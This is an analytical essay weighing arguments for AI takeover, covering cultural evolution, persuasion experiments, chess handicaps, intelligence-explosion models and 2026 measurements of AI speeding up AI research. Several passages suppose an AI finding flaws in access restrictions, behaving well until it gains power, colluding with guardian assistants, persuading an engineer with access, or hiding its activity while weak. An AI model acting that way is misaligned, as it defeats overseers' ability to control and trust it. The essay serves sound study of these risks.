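Henrich also relies on tests of apes and children. Darwinian Business' *Collective Brains* (2016) describes how Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 15 cognitive tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. The apes did almost as well as the children at spatial reasoning, tool use, causality and estimating quantities, but far worse at learning from others. According to Collins, in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, a trained chimpanzee will often beat adults at recalling the order of ten digits that flash briefly on a screen.

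These tests are weaker evidence than they look. Testing two-year-olds mostly removes the effect of schooling, but it also removes years of brain growth, so we can't use it to work out how much of an adult's advantage over apes comes from each. The apes that did best on the digit test had practised, and people also improve with practice. The historical record is better evidence for Henrich's view. Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, point out that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and inherited more knowledge, not because he was smarter.

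### What the culture explanation implies about AI

Defenders of the premise have two replies. The first is that intelligence made culture possible. Chimpanzees raised in human homes were surrounded by human culture and still did not learn to read books or do algebra, so a difference in brains was necessary. Henrich's theory allows for this. In Collins's account of it, once people had fire, cutting tools and clothing, natural selection favoured those who were better at learning from others, so culture also shaped the brain. The second reply is that if the decisive human ability was learning from others, language models have a great deal of it, since they start out by learning from a large share of everything people have written.

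The other reply is that AI can share knowledge much better than people can. Patel argues in an earlier essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), that everyone is overlooking the collective advantages of AI, which have nothing to do with raw IQ. People can copy, merge and scale up digital minds. A surgeon trains for many years and most of the skill is lost when the surgeon retires, but once one model has learned a procedure, every copy can have it as soon as a file transfer finishes. A commenter on Patel's 2026 essay adds that a single human on the savannah isn't very powerful, whereas a single AI is already a collective.

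Research on cultural evolution gives some idea of how large this advantage might be. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, innovation depends on how well connected people are, how faithfully they pass on what they know, and how diverse their ideas and practices are. Copies of one model should be extremely well connected and pass on what they know extremely faithfully. But they may lack diversity, since ten thousand copies are likely to have similar ideas and the same blind spots. Developers could counter this by running different models together, though these would share what they learn less easily.

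The culture explanation badly weakens the gorilla comparison, but it also provides a different argument for the power premise. A large population of machines that learn from one another faster than people do could outgrow human civilisation. That would take longer than a single genius machine outwitting everybody, and people would have more chance to see it coming.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) argues that no machine could repeat the advances that separated humans from chimpanzees. He identifies two "zero-to-one" differences. Humans have symbolic language, which lets them represent and develop complex concepts, and technology that builds on earlier technology, while chimpanzees have neither. A superintelligence could improve on human predictions of how the planets move, but it could not go from no physics to physics, because people have already done that.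 People can also use physics, economics and game theory to reason about minds far more capable than their own, while chimpanzees can't reason about human politics at all. Vinding concludes that a sudden surge in capability confined to one AI system is unlikely, but says this doesn't justify complacency about the risks.

Vinding is probably right that people would understand much more about a superintelligence than chimpanzees understand about people, but understanding an opponent is often not enough to avoid defeat. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 men. Both sides had language, writing and firearms, so the winners needed only better weapons and organisation, not a zero-to-one step that the losers lacked. The battle also raises a difficulty for the power premise, because the winners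 were no more intelligent than the losers. Their lead came from an industrial economy that had taken generations to build, and a machine would need to build or take over something comparable.

### Authority, access and tools

In a 2026 essay, Patel argues that power comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and it gives its president a lot of authority. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but argues that companies are currently making AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at those tasks has little to do with power. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, and does not expect one AI to outthink everybody.

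A common answer is that social skill is part of intelligence, because charisma happens in the brain. The post *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* describes this as standard rationalist doctrine and mostly agrees. A superintelligence would then be charming by definition, as well as good at physics. But this leaves open whether the systems companies are building will improve as quickly at social skills as at programming.

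Trust may also matter less to an AI than to a politician. Stalin needed millions of people to carry out his orders, while an AI could give much of the work to copies of itself. It would still depend on people for electricity, chips and most physical labour until machines could provide these too. Even if Patel's forecast is right and automated firms outcompete all the others, people could lose control of the economy without any AI scheming against them.

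In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's impact depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think it should be compared with people who are using AI. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but argue that people would lose control only if those capabilities turned into power. They think people can prevent that with ordinary measures, such as giving each system access only to what its task requires and monitoring what it does.

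Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a utility and its regulators decide whether an AI system may run a power grid, however intelligent the system is.

In the follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor also answer Scott Alexander, who had objected that there was no reason to expect evolution on the savannah to have brought human forecasting to the best possible level. They say they never claimed it had. They think that human ability depends on tools and training, and that trained teams with fairly simple software can already forecast nearly as accurately as the available data allow.

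The main question is whether external limits would hold against a capable system that looked for ways around them. Restricting access works only if the enforcing software has no flaws the AI can find and nobody with the authority to lift the restrictions does so by mistake. Comparing AI with people who use AI also assumes that those people can trust their AI assistants. Assistants that share the goals of the system they are supposed to guard against are no help. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. Market pressure is a good reason to expect companies to fix AI that visibly misbehaves, but it gives no protection against AI that behaves well until it has enough power.

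### Long-term strategy in a noisy world

Barak and Edelman, both computer scientists, accept that AI may far surpass people in many fields but doubt that it would take over. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, from long-term ones, such as choosing a company's strategy for the next decade. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, but nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. The further ahead one looks, the more chance and other people's decisions matter, until even the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive, and they doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

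They support this with Swedish men's average scores on army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues compiled by occupation. The average for all men is about 5.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
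| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |

The average chief executive of a large Swedish company scored higher than about 80% of men on cognitive tests, and the average doctor higher than about 88%. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would instead come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

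The same figures also show that intelligence matters to some extent. Every group of leaders scores above average, and executives' scores rise with the size of their companies. The more serious problem is that all these men have human brains, so their intelligence varies within a narrow range, and factors such as ambition and luck can easily outweigh the differences in their scores. Similarly, height may not predict which professional basketball player earns the most, but that doesn't mean a team of people of average height would do well against professionals.

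Patel cites a related pattern from the economist Garett Jones. An individual's IQ is only modestly correlated with that person's income, but a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Jones argues that this is because intelligence benefits other people, since smarter societies cooperate and save more. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. If this is right, a large population of intelligent machines could be powerful even if no single one was. But the correlation is weak support, because good schools and healthy childhoods raise test scores, and rich countries have more of both.

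One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that works, so a takeover is possible even if returns generally diminish. Another commenter pointed out that scientists also pursue long-term plans. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, and nobody could tell at first whether the outline would be useful.

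An AI might beat people without a better strategy, by acting faster. If two firms plan equally well but one carries out its plans ten times faster, the faster firm will usually win. Barak and Edelman's conclusion therefore depends on people having short-term AI about as good as their opponent's. One of their supporting points is also out of date. In 2022, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had achieved little outside games and similarly simple settings. Developers now use it to train leading models in programming and mathematics.

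### Experiments on persuasion

An AI with no body or legal authority could still get a lot done by persuading people. Among the sceptics, Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with persuasion, noting that a human's greater intelligence is little use in talking a dog out of a bone. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

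In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who might be a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI instead. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of these debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to research them, and could win up to £1,000.

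| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 workers | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Within each experiment, the AI's lead over debaters was 6.0 points before this coaching and 4.1 points after it. No individual persuader had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average.

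The AI's lead seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims. So the experiments are evidence that speed gives a large advantage, but not that a superior mind could find an irresistible argument that humans couldn't.

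In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted this type of test in advance, because people often give to charity voluntarily. Their objection is reasonable, since giving away a few pence is very different from handing over a company's passwords. But the result refutes the broader idea that trained humans are already about as persuasive as anything can be.

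The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

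All of these participants had agreed to a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot the researchers had built. After four weeks of normal use, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally over the next eight weeks. Another group used a normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

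Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the effects were 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) and 21 points. Four in ten users in the covert group never encountered the topic. Among those who did, the estimated effect was still only about 0.07 standard deviations. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. If persuasion depends on volume, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, a chatbot that has to stay inconspicuous loses most of its advantage. Users still rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the normal one and were less willing to keep using it.

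Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a determined company could have a larger effect, because they kept their instruction mild and did not train the model to persuade. Their result mainly counts against the fear that AI could quietly change what a whole population thinks. An AI trying to take control might need the help of only a few people, such as an engineer with the right access, and could spend hours in open conversation with each of them. Neither experiment tested whether AI can talk someone into doing something dangerous or illegal.

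### Chess with missing pieces

Chess offers a way to measure how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. The Elo system predicts a player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two players' ratings, and $E_A$ is player A's expected score. This is 0.5 when the ratings are equal, 0.76 when A leads by 200 points, 0.91 at 400 and 0.99 at 800. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford puts a beginner at around 1000, a strong club player at 1800 and the best engines (chess programs) above 3600, over 700 points higher than the human record.

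Those figures apply to games in which both sides start with all their pieces. In 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and took a small handicap in each, such as a missing pawn. Komodo won the match 2½–1½. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, which started each one without a knight. Smerdon won 5–1.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much the missing knight weakened Komodo. A score of 5 out of 6 corresponds to a rating lead of 280 points, because 400 × log₁₀(5) ≈ 280. If Smerdon's rating was about 2500 and Komodo's was about 3400 with all its pieces, then without the knight Komodo played like someone rated about 2220, a drop of almost 1,200 points. It would still have been much too strong for most people, since a player rated 1500 could expect to score only about 2% against it. Six games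 are a small sample, and the effect of losing a knight depends on the opponent, because weaker players are worse at exploiting an extra piece.

The size of the handicap an engine can overcome also depends on the engine. Programmers later trained versions of the engine Leela specifically to play with missing pieces. These versions avoid exchanges and set traps that a person is likely to fall into. They have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight, and many club players after starting without a queen. But skill can't make up for every deficit. A player with only a king can't win against a king and queen, and will lose to any competent amateur.

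This supports a modest version of the power premise, that a large enough advantage in skill can overcome a considerable disadvantage in resources. We can't infer from it whether an AI that started with a few rented computers, facing eight billion people, could overcome its disadvantage, as a chess engine playing without a knight can, or would be too far behind to win however skilled it was, like a player with only a king.

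In some ways chess makes intelligence look more powerful than it is. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and an engine can practise millions of games, but no one can practise taking over the world. Patel notes that people's intuitions about power come partly from games designed to reward strategic reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor add that chess rewards fast calculation, which most real tasks don't require. A human chess player also has to play alone, while a government facing a hostile AI could consult other AI systems or cut off the electricity.

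In other ways, chess makes intelligence look less powerful than it is. A player who is a knight down can't earn money and buy another knight, invent a new piece, or hide that a game is going on. An AI that began with very little could do the equivalent of all three, so its chances of gaining power would depend heavily on whether people noticed it while it was still weak.

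## Testing whether AI can raise its own intelligence

If the self-improvement premise is true, AI can make AI progress accelerate, and people may have little time to notice a dangerous system while it is still weak. People often confuse the premise with the weaker claim that AI can help with AI research, which few still dispute, and with the stronger claim that there will be an intelligence explosion. The stronger claim doesn't follow from the premise, because progress could accelerate for a while and then level off before AI far surpassed humans.

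### From Good's argument to an equation

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes in full the single paragraph in which I. J. Good made his argument in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

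The first step of this argument works. Suppose the machine is the best that people could design. If it is a better designer than people are, it can design something better than itself, provided that something better is possible. The same reasoning then applies to the new machine. But the total gain from an endless series of improvements can still be small. If one generation is 10% more capable than the last, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

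In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers identified the assumption that would rule this out, the proportionality thesis. In the 2012 wording that Yudkowsky quotes, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that can then be designed. Each gain of 10% would lead to another gain of 10%, so 49 generations would multiply capability by more than 100.

The thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If each takes a year, the hundredfold increase takes 49 years. If the first takes a year but smarter machines work proportionally faster, so that each later generation takes 1/1.1 as long as the one before, the total stays under 11 years, however many generations there are.

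Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a version in terms of rates. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of the book, writes it as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and $R$ is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. While people do all the work, $O$ depends on their number and skill. Once the AI does a large share of the work, $O$ rises as $I$ rises. If $O$ is proportional to $I$ and $R$ stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

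Yudkowsky's 2013 paper is about the returns an AI would get from putting intellectual work into improving itself. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he says he does not mean it as evidence about AI. A reactor's behavior depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. In Chicago *k* reached 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because some neutrons came late, from fission products that took time to decay. With the same *k* and no late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

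The length of each improvement cycle can matter as much as how much the AI improves in it. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory needs years for one cycle, while an AI that can rewrite its own software might need days.

### What decides between a fizzle and an explosion

A simple equation shows how sensitive the outcome is to returns. Let capability start at 1 and grow at a rate equal to its own *r*-th power, with time in years:

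$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I^{\,r}, \qquad I(0) = 1$$

| *r* | Capability after three months | Time to reach 100 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 99 years | Grows by the same amount every year |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 18 years | Grows by more each year, but by a falling percentage |
| 1 | 1.28 | 4.6 years | Doubles about every eight months |
| 1.1 | 1.29 | 3.7 years | Runs to infinity after 10 years |
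| 2 | 1.33 | 0.99 years | Runs to infinity after one year |

An equation that gives an infinite result must stop applying at some point, because any real system runs into limits on energy, hardware or the problem itself. But a system could become extremely capable before that happened.

If optimisation power in Bostrom's equation grows as $I^a$ and recalcitrance as $I^b$, then the exponent *r* is $a - b$. For example, suppose that doubling an AI's capability doubles the research it gets done, so *a* is 1, and makes the next unit of capability 1.4 times as hard to find, so *b* is about 0.5. Then *r* is about 0.5. People who agree that AI can do research and that research gets harder can still disagree about the sizes of *a* and *b*, and so about whether there will be an explosion.

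Early data can't settle this, because all five systems in the table start out improving at the same speed, and after three months the system with *r* = 2 is only about 5% ahead of the one with *r* = 0.5.

We can't work out *r* from a definition of intelligence. Under the goal-achievement definition, a system becomes more intelligent when it achieves goals in more environments, most of which have nothing to do with designing AI. A system could get much better at chess, law and diagnosis without getting better at inventing training methods. Chalmers allowed for this by pointing out that the argument works for any capacity that helps create systems with more of the same capacity, provided the abilities we care about increase with it. This is a sensible revision, but someone still has to identify such a capacity and measure its returns.

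The value of *r* also depends on the units. Suppose we measure an AI's capability by the computing power a fixed method would need to match it, and this figure doubles every year for the best AI. Growth is then exponential and *r* is 1. On an index that adds ten points for every doubling, the same growth is linear and *r* is 0. So a "linear" rise in AI capability is not necessarily slow or harmless. Only growth to infinity in a finite time looks the same in both units.

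### Hanson and the whole economy

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might pass a critical point and reach superintelligence within weeks. Hanson answered that progress comes from many small innovations across the economy. He argued that no single project is likely to get far ahead of everyone else, because firms buy from, copy and learn from one another.

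Yudkowsky's 2013 paper includes a version of this view, which he attributes to Hanson while warning that Hanson had not confirmed it. In this version, the world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades, as if *k* were slightly above 1. Switching from brains to chips would not obviously change that, and an AI that could match one person would add very little to an economy of seven billion people.

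Hanson still expected fast progress. He predicted that an economy run by machine minds would double every one to twelve months. At one doubling a month, it would grow a hundredfold in less than seven months. Hanson objects mainly to the idea that one machine takes over, but people could also lose control of a whole economy growing that fast.

Yudkowsky replied that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computers to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself. He added that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and concluded that substantial gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more effort. He calls that comparison "incredibly oversimplified". If Henrich is right about culture,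 some of the later gains in human abilities came from accumulated knowledge rather than better brains.

The AI industry of 2026 partly supports both sides. AI research takes place in a few companies with enormous data centres, which is more concentrated than Hanson's picture suggests. But the lead has changed hands. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI pulled ahead after its reasoning models appeared in 2024 and that Anthropic later caught up. Hanson would expect this of competing firms, though it would be much weaker evidence for his view if one of them reached a much higher *r* before the others.

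### Diminishing returns

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet argued that a brain achieves little without a suitable environment and the knowledge of a civilisation, and that civilisations, not individuals, build things cleverer than a person. He also argued that we already know how self-improving systems behave, because science is one. Better science produces better tools for doing science, yet physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, despite a huge increase in the number of physicists.

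The point about civilisation resembles Henrich's, and it too is weaker against thousands of cooperating copies of a model than against a lone machine. The record of science is a more serious objection. But "about as much" depends on how we rate discoveries as different as quantum mechanics and the Higgs boson, so this is again a straight line on a scale whose units nobody has justified.

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* is the most thorough critique of this kind. An explosion requires growth to accelerate over many doublings, and Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs much better support than Chalmers or Bostrom gave it. He argues that good ideas become harder to find and that a single slow step can hold up a whole process. He also points out that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear improvements in performance, as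 in chess.

One of Thorstad's main examples is the computer chip. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling took steadily more researchers, eventually more than 18 times as many as in the early 1970s.

But the same figures can also support the case for an explosion. An 18-fold rise over about forty years means that each doubling of chip density needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If the chips themselves had done the research, with each doubling of density also doubling the research effort, effort would have grown far faster than difficulty, and *r* would have been about 1.8. This leaves out factories and experiments, which chips could not have replaced. Diminishing returns stop an explosion only if they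 are steep enough to outweigh the growth in effort, and Thorstad's example does not show that they are.

The returns could be much worse in AI research than they were in chip design. In an extreme case that Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", the return on work is only the logarithm of the amount invested. With base-10 logarithms, an AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets back 3. If it then invests all 1,003, it gets back 3.0013, so reinvesting the extra 3 gains it almost nothing.

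Benthall makes a related point with Bostrom's equation. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth settles to a constant rate and there is no explosion. Benthall then tries to show that recalcitrance is high, at least for prediction. A system can predict better in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, up to perfect accuracy, or faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better prior beliefs, but Benthall says it can't improve these intelligently, because a prior is by definition whatever the system did not learn from data. It can also collect better data, which requires interacting with the outside world.

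We can learn little from the limits on accuracy and speed unless we know how close present systems are to them. The argument about priors is also weaker than it looks, because developers change a model's built-in expectations whenever they change its architecture, and they can try many designs and keep the one that best predicts unseen text. An AI that did their job could do the same. Benthall's point about data and hardware is stronger, but AI companies already spend heavily on both, so a system does not have to improve in isolation.

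### Computing power and experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. A model can generate a thousand ideas for changing a training method in an afternoon, but finding out which ones help may take weeks on thousands of chips. The need for these tests is probably the best current reason to doubt that AI research will speed up very much.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that choose which ideas to test. Every test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. An agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best idea available; otherwise it picks one at random. If one idea in ten is good, an agent with intelligence 0.9 picks a good one 91% of the time and an agent with intelligence 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the first finds good ideas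 4.8 times as fast. As good ideas become rarer, this ratio rises toward a limit of 9. In a world of slow physical tests, even an agent that always picked the best idea took 902 units of time to find everything, compared with 9.4 in a digital world.

The ceiling of 9 follows from Luuk's choice of an agent with intelligence 0.1 as the baseline. That agent already finds the best idea at least one time in ten, which is a high rate for a difficult research field. The ceiling would be 900 if the baseline agent had intelligence 0.001. Luuk also acknowledges that purely digital work has much weaker bottlenecks, and AI research is mostly digital. Even so, better choices can't shorten the tests themselves, so progress also depends on how many tests can run at once and how small they can be.

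How much this matters depends on whether good thinking can substitute for experiments. Two simple models give very different answers. In a Cobb–Douglas model, which economists often use, research speed is the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. In the other model, half of every research cycle is spent waiting for training runs, and nothing can shorten the wait.

| Speed-up of researchers' work | Research speed, Cobb–Douglas model | Research speed, model with fixed waiting |
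|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |

If the Cobb–Douglas model is right, further automation would keep speeding up research. In the fixed-waiting model, almost all the gain comes early, and making researchers another ten times faster would add almost nothing. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because researchers can redesign experiments to use less computing power but can't do without experiments. A company that had already doubled its pace of research could therefore keep accelerating for a long time or soon level off.

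### Measurements of fast progress

Much of the evidence from 2026 shows that AI is improving quickly, but not why. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour for the best models in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

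That is extremely fast, and programming skill is useful for AI research. But horizons could double every few months even if people did all the research, as long as companies kept buying chips and hiring. A steady doubling time also means that progress measured in doublings is not accelerating, although going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may not be the same achievement as going from 20 hours to 40. The models did worse where success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

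The most dramatic figure is for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before later training turns it into an assistant. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

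AI-assisted research might have caused the change, but gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of human research and a backlog of unused computing power took effect within a few months. Such a catch-up would produce the same bend in the curve, but would not continue at the same rate. We can't tell from OpenAI's figures which explanation is right, because they include neither the computing power used for each model nor the AI's share of the research.

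Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Conversely, METR noted in December that the recent bend in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broader capability indices, as Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

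When broader measures show acceleration, it is uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning has been easiest to use because computers can check answers automatically. It is much harder to check whether an AI has chosen a promising research direction.

### Measurements of AI speeding up AI

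The most direct evidence comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic between August and October 2026. They had access to internal benchmark scores and to figures on training compute and staffing, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

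Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which on the simplest reading means that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

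Outsiders can't check the most important step, whether AI caused the faster pace of AI R&D at Anthropic, because most of the evidence for it is hidden. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The public data are mainly evidence of the faster pace itself.

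A rival explanation, from nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 could have come from the same one-time change in training methods that OpenAI made a year earlier. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and nobody attributed that to AI doing the research, because the agents of the time were not good enough. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued. A one-time change in methods should leave Anthropic's pace steady at the new level, whereas self-improvement with high enough returns should make it rise again.

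Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, worked out what the estimate would imply if it is right. Training compute also contributes to overall progress and was not growing faster, so the search for better methods must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts that speed-up at two to three times. In the Cobb–Douglas model, researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive to achieve this. Better methods also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimated productivity gain to about ten times. Anthropic's employees informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

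The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ten depends heavily on the Cobb–Douglas assumption and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but that does not make people better at judging their effect.

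Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR's higher estimate simply reflected what its team expected.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in October. Its safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article published that month in the online publication Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index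 had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

This evidence addresses the right question because Google looked at the pace of the whole process, not only at how much code AI wrote. It also shows that the amount of code can be misleading. If writing code takes up a fifth of a project's time, doing it instantly makes the project only 25% faster.

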